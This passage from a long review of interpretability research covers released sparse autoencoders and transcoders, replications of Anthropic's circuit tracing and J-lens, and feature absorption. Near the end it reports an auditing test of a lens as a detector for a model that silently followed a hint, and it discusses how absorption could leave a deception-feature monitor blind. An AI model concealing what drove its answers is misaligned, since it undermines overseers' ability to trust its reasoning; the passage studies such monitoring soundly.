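Gemma Scope 2 is by far the largest of these releases. The five sizes of Gemma 3 have 188 layers in total. For each layer, Google trained SAEs at three locations, with two dictionary sizes and two sparsity levels, for both the base model and the chat version. That makes about 4,500 SAEs, not counting the transcoders and the extra versions for selected layers. To save compute, the team made the chat model's SAEs by continuing to train the base model's SAEs on the chat model's own replies.

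Licences affect what other researchers can do with released components. CC-BY-4.0 and Apache 2.0 allow almost any use with credit. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) used transcoders released under each of these licences, as well as Hanna's Qwen3 transcoders, which are under the similarly permissive MIT licence. But using one set of cross-layer transcoders required their author's permission.

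Qwen-Scope has stricter terms. Its model card prohibits using the tools to interfere with a model's capabilities for "non-scientific research purposes". It also bans using them to produce harmful content, including content that violates "socialist core values", and reserves the final interpretation for the project's owner. Ordinary research appears to be allowed, but a safety researcher who steers a model towards harmful answers to test its safeguards might reasonably want clearer terms.

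### Did the largest sets come from the models' owners?

The three broadest sets came from Google and Alibaba, which trained the language models as well as the SAEs. Llama Scope is the strongest example of a broad set from outsiders, since a university team trained it on another organisation's model. Its 256 SAEs cover four locations in each of the model's 32 layers, at two sizes, and have about 21 million features, roughly two-thirds as many as Gemma Scope. The gap between outsiders and model owners in 2024 was therefore smaller than Google's compute budget suggests.

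*Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* is a newer exception. Its developer trained one SAE for each of the 64 layers of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, whereas Gemma Scope covered only three layers of a 27-billion-parameter model. Each SAE was trained on 110 million tokens of programming text. Google used at least 36 times as many tokens per SAE for Gemma Scope, but Alibaba used only 500 million for Qwen-Scope, according to Alibaba Cloud. Outsiders can evidently cover every layer of a fairly large model if they train on less text and at only one location per layer.

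Besides compute, model owners have the advantage of access to the original training data. Google and Alibaba trained their SAEs on the kind of text their models had learned from, while outsiders have to guess which public datasets are similar. The choice of text affects how well the SAEs work. When the developer of the Qwen3.8 SAEs continued training them on more code, they became worse at reconstructing the model's reasoning text.

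Companies also have their own uses for SAEs. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team describes a model that mixed Chinese into its answers to English prompts. The team found that a feature for Chinese text was strongly active, and suppressing it stopped the mixing. The team then used such features to reduce the problem during training. So Alibaba would probably have trained SAEs for Qwen even if no outside researcher had wanted them, though it didn't have to publish them.

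But outsiders can't rely on companies to keep releasing components. By December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made fundamental SAE research a lower priority, according to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. It published Gemma Scope 2 as a service to other researchers, about nine months after Gemma 3 came out. A company may also cover only some of its models, and Qwen-Scope mostly covers base models. At about the same time, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) promised SAEs for the chat versions of three Qwen3 models, citing the high cost of training and the limited number of open SAEs. The team, from Alibaba and the Beijing Institute of Technology, had 14 GPUs and trained SAEs for every layer of the two smaller models but only for the first nine layers of the 8-billion-parameter one.

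### What this leaves to outsiders

Outside researchers have added most for models whose developers released no SAEs. Goodfire's SAE for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, let researchers look for features in a frontier-scale reasoning model without training their own. Lin and Chanin report that Neuronpedia has also added SAEs by Karvonen for the middle layers of four Qwen3 models, and one by Bartosz Cywiński for Olmo 3 32B. The Olmo models are especially useful because the Allen Institute publishes their training data, so a researcher can look up which texts might have taught the model a feature. An SAE for one layer is often enough to find or steer a concept, but not to trace a circuit through the model.

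Anthropic has no open-weight models of its own, which puts it in a similar position to outside researchers. The dictionaries it trained on Claude would be of little use to people who can't run Claude, so it trained the public NLAs on models from Google and Meta. It also published the training code, and Neuronpedia accepts NLAs that other people have trained.

OpenMOSS, another outside group, developed a new kind of component called Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention) because attribution graphs can't explain a model's attention patterns. Lorsa replaces a model's attention with sparse features, much as a transcoder replaces an MLP. OpenMOSS released these components for Qwen3-1.7B. Lin and colleagues describe graphs that combine them with transcoders and show which pairs of features led the model to attend from one token to another. Qwen3-1.7B is small, but no lab had released an equivalent for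 an open model by then.

Finally, released components let outsiders test the tools that other people use. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) checks whether published feature labels hold across languages and rewordings. It uses Google's SAEs for every layer of Gemma 3 27B, then repeats the main analyses on two smaller Gemma models and on Llama Scope. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) compares SAEs for eight models, from GPT-2 Small to Gemma 3 27B. Few university groups could have trained all of these SAEs for one paper.

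Such tests depend on good documentation. Language models produce extremely large activations at a few tokens, often the first, and these can distort both training and evaluation. Google and the Fudan team left out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. The Qwen team filtered out activations above a certain size, but *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* points out that the team never specified the threshold. Other researchers therefore can't reproduce the filtering exactly, even though they have the SAEs.

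### Comparing transcoder designs

Comparing designs is also feasible on small models. The joint report of August 2025 includes the most extensive public comparison of transcoder designs up to that date, which lab staff and outsiders carried out together. It asked whether the advantages of CLTs justify their cost. In a CLT, each feature needs a separate decoder for its own layer and for every later layer, so a model with *L* layers needs *L*(*L* + 1)/2 sets of decoders:

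| Layers in the model | Per-layer transcoders | CLT |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (GPT-2 Small) | 12 | 78 |
| 64 (Qwen3.8-27B) | 64 | 2,080 |

Google released CLTs only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. The joint study's CLTs for GPT-2 Small had 32,768 features per layer, which comes to about 2.3 billion parameters for a language model with 124 million. Lindsey and colleagues compared them with per-layer transcoders that had four times as many features and so a similar number of parameters. They trained every design on 100 million tokens and measured four things:

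- *Sparsity* is the average number of active features per token.
- *Reconstruction error* is the squared error as a share of the error from always guessing the average activation.
- *KL divergence* measures how far the model's predictions move when transcoders replace all its MLPs. It is the sum of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*) over the possible next tokens, where *p* is the original model's probability and *q* is the replacement's.
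- *Replacement score* is the share of the influence on the output that an attribution graph traces back to the prompt's tokens. The rest comes from the error nodes.

In the invented Dallas graph from the section on outside methods, the "Dallas" token had an influence of 0.55 and the error 0.15. The "capital" token had the remaining 0.30, so the replacement score is 0.55 + 0.30 = 0.85.

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) generally had better replacement scores than per-layer transcoders on 260 test prompts, but the difference was not dramatic. JumpReLU worked best for the CLTs but needed careful tuning, so Lindsey and colleagues consider TopK a solid alternative. They also found it better to train transcoders with 5 to 10 times more active features than the final graph should have, then prune the extra ones. They had begun testing a version of TopK that divides a fixed number of active features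 among all layers. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) also examines how to divide them.

Two ways to improve transcoders with less compute gave mixed results. The first was a skip connection, which EleutherAI's Gonçalo Paulo and others had studied. It adds a linear map from the MLP's input to the transcoder's output, so the features need to explain only the nonlinear part. In principle, it could also carry a feature's effect into later layers using much less compute than a CLT. On GPT-2, skip connections lowered the reconstruction error but didn't improve the replacement score. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the linear map also passes on errors from earlier layers. The reconstruction error takes the linear map's contribution into account, but the replacement score doesn't.

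The second was fine-tuning, in which the researchers trained finished transcoders further to match the original model's predictions. They tried it on per-layer transcoders with skip connections:

| Measure on GPT-2 | Before | After | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.33 | 0.20 | Lower |
| Reconstruction error | 0.226 | 0.23 | Lower |
| Replacement score | 0.723 | 0.705 | Higher |

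The improvement in KL divergence is substantial. If the original model gives "Austin" a probability of 0.8 and only one other token is possible, a replacement that gives "Austin" 0.4 has a divergence of 0.33, and one that gives it 0.5 has a divergence of 0.19. But the replacement score fell slightly, so the fine-tuned transcoders predicted the model's answers better while their graphs captured a little less of how it reached them. Lindsey and colleagues stopped there, though they think a different weighting of the two goals might have worked.

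Google DeepMind was more favourable to skip connections, calling them "strictly beneficial" for Gemma 3 and recommending the versions that have them. McDougall and colleagues found that skip connections lowered reconstruction error, as the joint study had, and also made graphs sparser. However, the graphs they show come from a single prompt on the 1-billion-parameter chat model. McDougall and Nanda worked on both projects, so this isn't a dispute between labs and outsiders. The difference may come from the language models. On Llama 3.2 1B, the joint study also found that skip connections helped overall, though less than CLTs did. Experiments on GPT-2 take little compute, but a design that fails there may still be worth testing on a newer model.

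## Replications of lab results by outsiders

Outsiders can repeat many of the lab teams' experiments using published models, transcoders and code. They may rebuild a lab's method, test the lab's claim on another model, or improve the method, and each gives different evidence.

Outsiders rebuild a method by writing new code from the published description, as EleutherAI did with Attribute. If the new code gives the same results, the description was complete and a bug probably didn't cause the lab's results. But two correct programs can implement the same misleading method, so a rebuild is weak evidence for the lab's conclusions.

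Outsiders test a lab's claim by checking whether another model works the way the lab's model does. Improving a method usually involves first rebuilding it and running it on several models, so the same project often provides all three kinds of evidence.

### Testing results on Claude by analogy

Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's parameters, so outsiders can't record its activations or repeat an experiment on it. They can only test whether open-weight models such as Gemma, Llama or Qwen do something similar. If an outsider finds a mechanism in Gemma 2 that Anthropic reported in Claude 3.5 Haiku, it becomes more likely that language models in general learn that mechanism and that Anthropic interpreted Haiku correctly. But the measurements on Haiku itself would still not have been checked by anyone outside Anthropic.

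A failure is harder to interpret. Anthropic may have misread Claude, the other model may work differently, or the outsider may have made a mistake. How much a failure should count depends on how likely the other model was to show the effect at all. Suppose a reader starts out 80% confident in a claim, and the test has a 5% chance of finding the effect when the claim is false. These invented numbers give the reader's confidence afterwards:

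| Chance that this model shows the effect if the claim is true | Confidence after a success | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 30% |
| 50% | 98% | 68% |
| 10% | 89% | 79% |

If nobody expected a model to show the effect, a failed replication on it is almost no evidence against the original result, though a successful one is still substantial evidence for it.

Testing several models helps show why a result does or doesn't replicate. A replication of Anthropic's work on emotion concepts, for example, used six open-weight models. An effect that appears only in the larger models probably depends on capability, while one that appears only in one company's models more likely comes from how that company trains them. A bug in shared code could still affect all six results.

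### Circuit tracing on small models

The three public or semi-public versions of circuit tracing, from EleutherAI, Goodfire and Anthropic's fellows, reproduced many of Anthropic's findings. Lindsey and colleagues write that the graphs generally made sense, though some parts were missing and no one could interpret others.

The Dallas example has held up best. Gemma 2 2B, like Haiku, identifies Texas as an intermediate step before answering "Austin". *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier study by some of the same researchers found very similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B. That study, from Stanford and the non-profit Transluce, traced the model's own neurons instead of transcoder features. The intermediate step therefore appears in models from three companies and isn't an artifact of the transcoder.

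Lindsey and colleagues described other results from small models as often less "exciting". Anthropic had used its graphs to study how Haiku plans ahead and avoids inventing facts. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B do less of this, so there is less to trace. Hanna and colleagues traced how Gemma 2 2B continues "The keys on the cabinet", where the verb has to agree with "keys". One feature in that graph responds to the ends of plural subjects.

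Hanna and a colleague, Mueller, studied how Llama 3.2 1B processes the fragment "Because the suspect changed the file". The file may be what the suspect changed, or it may be the subject of the next clause, as in "Because the suspect changed the file was discarded". The graphs contained features that mark the end of a clause and others that mark a word as a subject. When they altered these features, the model continued the fragment differently. No lab had published this result, which matters to linguists whether or not it matters for AI safety.

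Goodfire used its own version on a problem that researchers had already studied by other means. GPT-2 tends to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. One feature in Goodfire's graph became active only when the first year ended in a number close to 11, and it raised the scores of larger numbers and lowered those of smaller ones. Other features promoted large numbers whatever the first year was, which gives the right answer more often than chance. One feature promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task.

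An earlier study by Hanna and others described the same behaviour in terms of larger components that apply to many years. The two accounts are compatible, but a reader would draw different conclusions from them about how general the model's rule is. Goodfire's researchers think the narrow features probably come from training transcoders to be sparse.

### What the replications exposed

Transcoders can hide the overall shape of a computation. Kantamneni and colleagues presented evidence that language models place numbers along a helix and add them by combining angles. A simpler version with last digits shows why this is efficient. If the digits 0 to 9 are placed around a clock face with ten positions, one rule covers all 100 pairs of digits, which is to start at 0, move forward by the first digit, and then move forward by the second. For 6 and 9, this ends at 5, the last digit of 15.

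Attribution graphs of the same task show what Lindsey and colleagues call "lookup table features", which respond to particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. With one such feature for each pair of final digits, the model would seem to have memorised up to 100 answers. Because a transcoder's training doesn't reward it for keeping the circle intact, it can give the right output for every prompt and still mislead a researcher about the model's method.

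Each graph also describes only one prompt. It can show how the model works out 57 + 39, but researchers have to compare many graphs to see the general procedure for adding two numbers. Lindsey and colleagues add that in many cases, so much of the influence comes from error nodes that the important circuit can't be traced.

Anthropic had reported versions of these problems itself. The outside work showed that they also arise with open models and other people's transcoders, so they are not specific to Claude. Hanna and colleagues also got circuit-tracer to work on models with up to 14 billion parameters, whereas earlier open-source tools had stopped at 2 billion. A model's transcoders are often much larger than the model itself, so circuit-tracer leaves most of their weights on disk and loads each part only when needed.

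### Reading the graphs automatically

Grouping the features in one graph by hand can take a researcher one or two hours, which limits how many prompts anyone can study. At Stanford, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave this job to GPT-5 mini, a small commercial language model. Their procedure is simple:

1. The model writes a short description of each feature from five passages that activate it and the words it promotes or suppresses.
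2. It reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features and sorts them into named groups.
3. It assigns the remaining features to these groups in batches, or leaves them out.
4. It merges groups that mean the same thing and drops irrelevant ones.

This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with nearly 600 features. Patel and colleagues compared the groups with those people had made for 15 published graphs of Gemma 2 2B. In one test, a language model read a group's description and had to pick out the group's feature from ten candidates. In the other, it had to identify which five of ten passages activate a feature in the group.

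| Groups made by | Correct feature | Correct passages |
|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Random grouping | 22.1% | 54.7% |

These scores measure whether a group is easy to describe. A group of features about rivers would score well even if rivers had nothing to do with the model's answer.

The second experiment is more informative. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 questions like the Dallas one, 50 with an American state as the middle step and 50 with a country. GPT-5 mini produced a group for the right state or country in 97 of them. In two of the other three graphs, the features were present but the program missed them, and in the third they were absent after pruning. GPT-5 mini saw each question, so it may have looked for "Texas" because it could answer the question itself. But the groups it found were not just products of the labeling,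 because switching them off lowered the probability of the correct answer and doubling their strength raised it.

The procedure did worse on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to capture the known structure. Patel and colleagues also used it to look for unexpected results. They ran it on 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, had another model rate the graphs, and read the top ten, two of which were interesting. In one, Gemma was about to write "Fork" after "the highway begins to follow the North", and features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water. The full continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River", so the model may have been planning ahead. This is a workshop paper on one small model, and two graphs in a thousand is a low yield, but the search took little human time.

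Arora and colleagues automated the same step differently. They thought a feature's most strongly activating passages were a poor guide to its role, because the passages show only the text around the token where the feature activates. In Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a typical neuron only in the first three layers. Arora and colleagues therefore calculated which input words each neuron depends on and which possible answers it makes more likely. Their program groups neurons that match on both and writes a description of each group. A second model then tries to predict the measured effects from the description.

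On the capitals task, the automatic descriptions predicted effects on the output better than human labels did, with an average correlation of 0.81 against 0.65. They predicted dependence on the input about as well as human labels (0.77 against 0.78), but did clearly worse at this for the "say Austin" group. The same program found groups of neurons behind Llama's response to a prompt that got it to give harmful medical advice, and steering those groups changed the model's behaviour. None of this required Anthropic's team to take part. Both Stanford groups went beyond replication by making the labs' method practical to use on hundreds of prompts.

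### The J-lens in its first weeks

Anthropic announced the J-lens on 6 July 2026 in *A global workspace in language models*. The title refers to a neuroscience theory in which only a small part of the brain's activity is available for speech and deliberate reasoning. Anthropic claimed that the concepts the J-lens finds play a similar role in Claude.

Replications appeared within days, mostly as unreviewed blog posts, code pages or comments. Anthropic's own paper also came out on the company's website, and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel wrote in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (The Intrinsic Perspective) that he thought it unlikely ever to go through peer review.

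The replications came quickly mainly because fitting a J-lens takes little compute. It requires one backward pass for each number in an activation, repeated for each prompt. One engineer measured about 22 seconds per prompt for GPT-2 Medium on a modest GPU, and found little improvement beyond 100 prompts, which took 40 minutes. A working lens can need as few as 25 prompts of 128 tokens, or 3,200 tokens in all, whereas Google used billions of tokens to train each of its SAEs.

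Neuronpedia soon offered ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Its staff noticed that it was easy to push a swapped concept too hard in smaller models, and they had to edit fewer layers to get the intended answer. The developer of *JLence* rebuilt the method from Anthropic's description on an Apple laptop, for Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. According to the project's page, this was because no public code existed, although other testers checked their work against a library Anthropic had released. A rebuild made without the original code tests the written description better than one checked against that code.

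### The review Anthropic invited

The most detailed early replication of Anthropic's global workspace paper came from another lab. Anthropic asked several outside experts to comment on the paper, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache. The published commentaries (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) include one by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, also published as *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which reports a replication on an open-weight model. Nanda worked from an advance draft with two MATS scholars, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. Since this was one lab checking another with help from junior researchers, it doesn't count as a replication by outsiders. Nanda has no obvious interest in flattering a competitor, though he used to work at Anthropic.

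He separates four claims in the paper: models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory, the J-lens finds this memory better than the logit lens does, the lens is useful in practice, and the memory resembles a global workspace. He accepts the first two, expects the lens to be moderately useful for auditing models, and takes no strong view on the last.

The replication used Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, and its results were mixed:

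| Test | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Read the correct spelling of a misspelled word | Replicated |
| Read the English word for a concept in a foreign-language prompt | Replicated |
| Read a concept that a passage suggests but doesn't name | Low scores, though related words ranked high |
| Change what the model reports by swapping concepts | Weak positive effect |
| Have the model hold a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
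| Swap the middle step of a two-step question | Worked, but swapping the final answer worked better |
| Rhyme and arithmetic | Failed |

The result on two-step questions deserves the most attention. In Claude, swapping the middle step changed the answer more than swapping the answer itself did, at the layers where the middle step should matter. This was good evidence that the model uses the middle step. The alternative is that swapping "France" for another country changes the answer directly, because France and Paris lie in similar directions. On Qwen, the replication could not rule this out. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy, with too many closely related pairs like France and Paris. He attributes the failures on rhyme and arithmetic to the weaker model or to mistakes by his group. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody tested them in the review.

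Anthropic's division of the model's layers into three bands also transferred poorly. The company describes early layers that take in the text, middle layers that act as the workspace, and late layers that prepare the output. One way to look for such bands is to measure how similarly each pair of layers represents the same inputs. On Qwen, Nanda's group saw four or five overlapping bands with less distinct edges than in Claude. According to AXRLab's *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, Hoel found no clear three-part division when he ran Anthropic's code on open-weight models. Nanda's group and Hoel differ more in their conclusions than in their results. The workspace seems to exist in at least one open model, but the clear boundaries may be particular to Claude.

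The group also reported a new finding about Qwen, whose vocabulary includes single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does this mean". These tokens appeared in the lens after ambiguous sentences, including puns and crossword clues. When the researchers subtracted the corresponding directions, the model was less likely to identify "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" as a joke. They picked the example replies by hand and call the result preliminary.

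### The failure on GPT-2

The clearest negative result comes from an independent tester who describes himself as a beginner and used AI to write the code. He fitted the J-lens to GPT-2 Small and compared it with the logit lens on 60 prompts. For each prompt, he took the word the model rated most likely to come next and looked up its rank in each lens at each layer. The logit lens ranked the word higher at all 11 layers. It placed the word between 1st and 43rd, while the J-lens usually placed it in the thousands in the early layers. On GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters, the J-lens did better at one of 23 layers, where it ranked the word about 220th and the logit lens ranked it about 221st.

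He also tested whether the J-lens was better at predicting words further ahead, which is closer to its purpose. At each of the next five positions, the J-lens gave the true word several thousand times less probability than the logit lens did.

When the tester checked his code by replacing the Jacobian with the identity matrix, his J-lens gave exactly the logit lens's output, as the formula requires. His gradients also matched a direct numerical estimate to within one part in a million. Fitting on 150 sequences instead of 30 made no important difference. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each text, where activations are unusually large, improved the J-lens's typical early-layer rank from about 8,300 to about 400, but the J-lens was still far behind.

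The result seemed to reverse when he kept only the largest 1% of the entries in the Jacobian, as the J-lens then scored better at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts it produced only nine different top tokens, all filler such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often a good guess, so a lens that ignores the prompt can score well on this measure.

#### Is GPT-2 a fair test?

The main measure has the same weakness as the tuned lens's training goal: it favors lenses that show the next word early. Suppose that, at a middle layer on the Dallas prompt, one lens ranks "Austin" 2nd and "Texas" 40th, and another ranks "Texas" 1st and "Austin" 300th. The first lens scores better on the tester's main measure, but the second shows the hidden step. The second measure, which uses later words, is fairer, and the J-lens lost on that too.

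The J-lens also has little room to improve on the logit lens in GPT-2. Belrose and her co-authors had already noted in their work on the tuned lens that the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2. If the formats of the model's middle and final layers differ little, the J-lens's correction mostly adds noise. GPT-2 Small probably also can't answer many two-step questions without writing out the intermediate step, so the J-lens may find few such steps inside it.

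Model size alone does not explain the failure, however. *The Jacobian lens*, a chapter of an online tutorial, describes a partial reproduction on a model with only 0.8 billion parameters, about twice the size of GPT-2 Medium. The J-lens beat the logit lens on this model and passed all six reading tests, but the reproduction included none of the experiments that change activations.

The engineer who measured the cost of fitting found a more specific cause on GPT-2 Medium. Some directions in the Jacobian, connected with grammar and punctuation, were about ten times as strong as the rest. This could hide a concept. In an invented example, an activation has two numbers, 0.5 for the word "the" and 2 for "Texas". The logit lens uses them unchanged and ranks "Texas" first. If the Jacobian multiplies the first number by 10 and the second by 1, the scores become 5 and 2, and "the" ranks first.

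His fix was to add a multiple of the identity matrix to the Jacobian, *J* + λ*I*. With λ = 4 in the example, the multipliers become 14 and 5 and the scores 7 and 10, so "Texas" again has the higher score. As λ grows, the result approaches the plain logit lens, so a large λ was almost certain to perform about as well. But at layer 12 the mixture beat the logit lens, by 0.294 to 0.275 on his measure of next-word accuracy. The margin is small and comes from one model, with some samples as small as 32 prompts, but it suggests that the J-lens carries some useful information even in GPT-2, along with a lot of noise.

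The failure on GPT-2 is evidence against the idea that the J-lens gives better readings than the logit lens on any model. It is very weak evidence against the claim about Claude, because few people would have expected GPT-2 to have that kind of working memory. It belongs in the bottom row of the table of invented confidences. Nanda's failed replications on rhyme and arithmetic are more troubling for Anthropic, because Qwen 3.6 27B is a capable model that can do both to some extent.

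### Improved lenses

The J-lens is noisy in early layers, either because those layers hold nothing that a word could express or because errors build up as gradients pass back through the network. A variant called the R-lens was a test of the second explanation. It leaves the model's output unchanged and alters only how gradients flow backwards, using rules from an older method called layer-wise relevance propagation. Two of the rules show the idea:

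- **Normalisation.** Models rescale each activation to a standard size, so doubling the whole activation changes nothing after the rescaling. An ordinary gradient would therefore credit the activation as a whole with no effect. The R-lens treats the scaling factor as a constant, so the credit survives.
- **Products.** Part of each MLP multiplies two numbers that both depend on the activation. If they are 2 and 3, the output is 6, but the gradient method credits each of them with 6, or 12 in total. The R-lens halves both credits, and the total is 6 again.

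The developers compared both lenses on five kinds of prompt, including two-step facts, misspellings and rhymes. They counted how often the right concept was among each lens's top ten words at a given layer. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models, but its lead grew with model size and was widest on DeepSeek V4 Flash, the largest they tried. On a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens produced "Japan" from the word "sushi" at layer 2, while the J-lens did not do so until layer 14.

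Reading "Japan" so early could reflect a loose association between the words rather than a step in the answer. To check, the developers removed the concept's direction from the activations on 30 two-step questions. Removing the R-lens direction lowered accuracy more than removing the J-lens direction on nearly all models. This was also true when they edited only the first half of the layers, except on two smaller models. Early layers therefore seem to contain usable concepts, and the J-lens's noise there was at least partly a fault of the method. The R-lens also gave two or three bands of layers in Qwen 3.6 27B where the J-lens gave four or five, which is another reason to be cautious about the boundaries between bands.

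The R-lens is probably the work of both outside and lab researchers. Its files are on a page called *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, which belongs to Camila Blank, who worked on the replication with Nanda.

In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), from MIT and Cornell, try to explain why the lens works. They argue that it favours "coherent" features, which they compare to the directions in a physical system along which a small disturbance grows fastest and keeps its shape. In the two-prompt example of the averaged Jacobian, the effect on "Texas" was coherent and survived the averaging, while the effect on "Austin" changed sign and cancelled. When the researchers changed a task so that its features became more or less coherent, the lens's response changed as their theory predicted. If they are right, the J-lens could miss an important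 concept that the model uses differently in each context. They take no position on whether any of this amounts to a global workspace.

In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) split the lens's output into a prediction of the next few words and a small number of concepts. They report that this makes the lens much better at finding the correct intermediate concept. They work at Alibaba, so the paper is another company's work on the method rather than an outsider's.

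The J-lens is still limited to single tokens, so it cannot name even the number 22 when that number takes two tokens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) builds on the J-lens formula to identify such concepts, an extension Nanda had asked for in a review.

### A test as a detector

Most of these experiments test whether a lens finds the right word when the researcher already knows it. An auditor needs to find something unknown without raising too many false alarms. One reader of Nanda's review ran an auditing test and posted the results as a comment. He used Neuronpedia's lens for Qwen2.5 7B on a model that sometimes followed a hint in its prompt without saying so. He knew which replies did this, and he had set the test and the margin for success in advance.

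The lens scored 0.746 on examples it had not seen. A baseline that only counted words in the transcript, giving more weight to rare ones, scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin he required, so he concluded that he had no evidence that the lens was better than reading the text. The lens scored 0.620 when he removed the model's written reasoning and 0.59 when he removed random passages of the same length, a difference too small to draw conclusions from.

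Nanda had expected false positives, and the reader checked for them by testing the lens on prompts that contained no hint. It scored 0.591, with an uncertainty range from 0.532 to 0.659. The reader calls this chance level, but if chance on his scale is 0.5, the whole range is above it, so there may still be a weak spurious signal.

The engineer who worked on GPT-2 Medium calculated that such a detector would add less than 2% to the computation of each token if it watched for 1,000 chosen words at five layers, and about 90% if it scored the whole vocabulary at those layers. Its accuracy remains an open question, and the only outside figures so far come from one comment on one model with 7 billion parameters.

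## Outside criticism of lab methods, and the replies

A critic may repeat an experiment and get a different result, or accept the result and dispute what it means. In 2025, for example, a team repeated an Anthropic experiment on the open model Gemma 2, saw the same pattern, and showed that the training method had produced most of it. Such criticism doesn't require access to Claude, because if a method gives misleading answers on an open model, readers have reason to doubt its answers on a closed one.

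Most published criticism is about SAEs. Some critics ask whether SAE features are the concepts the model uses, and others ask whether the features are useful in practice when there are methods that need less compute.

### Feature absorption

A clearly labelled feature should activate whenever its concept is present. An auditor who monitors a deception feature relies on this when taking an inactive feature to mean there is no deception. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, showed that SAE features often fail to activate when their concept is present, and that the sparsity penalty causes this. They worked at LASR Labs, a London research programme, and at University College London and Decode Research.

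An invented example shows how it happens. A layer holds two numbers per token. The first is 1 if the word begins with "e", and the second is 1 if the word is "elephant". "Echo" therefore has the activation (1, 0) and "elephant" has (1, 1). Suppose an SAE has room for two dictionary entries, with the sparsity weight λ at 0.2 as before. Here are two dictionaries it could learn:

| Dictionary | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Strengths for "elephant" | Penalty for "elephant" |
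|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0.40 |
| Absorbing | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 0 and 1.41 | 0.28 |

Both dictionaries rebuild both words exactly, and both give "echo" the strengths 1 and 0. The absorbing dictionary has the lower penalty, so training selects it. Its encoder scores entry 1 by subtracting the second number from the first, which gives 1 for "echo" and 0 for "elephant". Anyone who looks at the words that activate entry 1 will see "echo", "edge" and "even" and label the entry "begins with e". That label is right for every word they see, but they won't see "elephant", because entry 2 has absorbed its first letter.

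Replacing the penalty with a fixed number of active features doesn't help. If the SAE can use only one feature per token, the absorbing dictionary still reconstructs "elephant" perfectly, while the faithful one leaves an error of 1.

Absorption lowers the loss only because every elephant token begins with "e". Suppose the model used the same elephant direction for the Hindi word "hathi", with the activation (0, 1). The absorbing dictionary's closest reconstruction would be (0.5, 0.5), an error of 0.5. Chanin and colleagues saw this dependence in artificial data, where their SAE recovered four features perfectly when the features occurred independently. When they made one feature occur only alongside another, the SAE absorbed the general one into the specific one. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this situation.

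#### The case of "short"

In Google's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, one feature at layer 3 appears to detect words that begin with "s". It does this fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found. But it does not activate on "short", which has its own feature. The "short" feature points in the "begins with s" direction only about a fifth as much as the main feature does, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of first-letter information.

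Chanin and colleagues then checked whether the model uses that information. They asked Gemma for the first letter of "short" and switched off features one at a time. Switching off the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the answer. After they removed its "begins with s" component, switching it off had no significant effect. The model therefore got the letter "s" from the "short" feature, which researchers would probably not have thought to check.

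Chanin and colleagues counted such cases by looking for words that a simple probe classified correctly and the first-letter features missed. They recorded an absorption only if a single other feature, pointing partly in the probe's direction, had a much larger effect than the rest. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of Google's, and it was more common in sparser SAEs and larger dictionaries. No SAE classified first letters as well as the probe. They set the thresholds by inspecting the data by hand. The count misses cases where several features share the absorbed information, so they think the true rate is higher. Their method stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the first-letter information to a later token.

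First letters are a convenient test because anyone can check the right answer. They aren't a safety concern, and nobody has shown in the same detail that a feature for deception has such gaps. But the cause is general and could apply there too, since every specific kind of deception is also deception, just as "elephant" always starts with "e".

#### The reply from newer designs

Bussmann, Nanda and others first described the Matryoshka SAE in December 2024. Because its first group of features must also rebuild the activation alone, absorption can raise the loss. Suppose the first group in the example contains only entry 1:

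- faithful dictionary, "elephant": error 1 for entry 1 alone, 0 for both entries, penalty 0.40, total 1.40
- absorbing dictionary, "elephant": error 2 for entry 1 alone, 0 for both entries, penalty 0.28, total 2.28

Training now favors the faithful one of the two dictionaries. This directly answers Chanin and colleagues, who had hoped that someone would build the hierarchy of concepts into the SAE, and it came within about three months. A test of eight designs, described below, gives little sign that the change makes SAEs more useful.

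Absorption affects attribution graphs too, because training also rewards transcoders for sparsity. A graph could omit a general step because several specific features had absorbed it. Chanin and colleagues warn that explaining a behaviour may take many more features than researchers expect.

### Different seeds, different features

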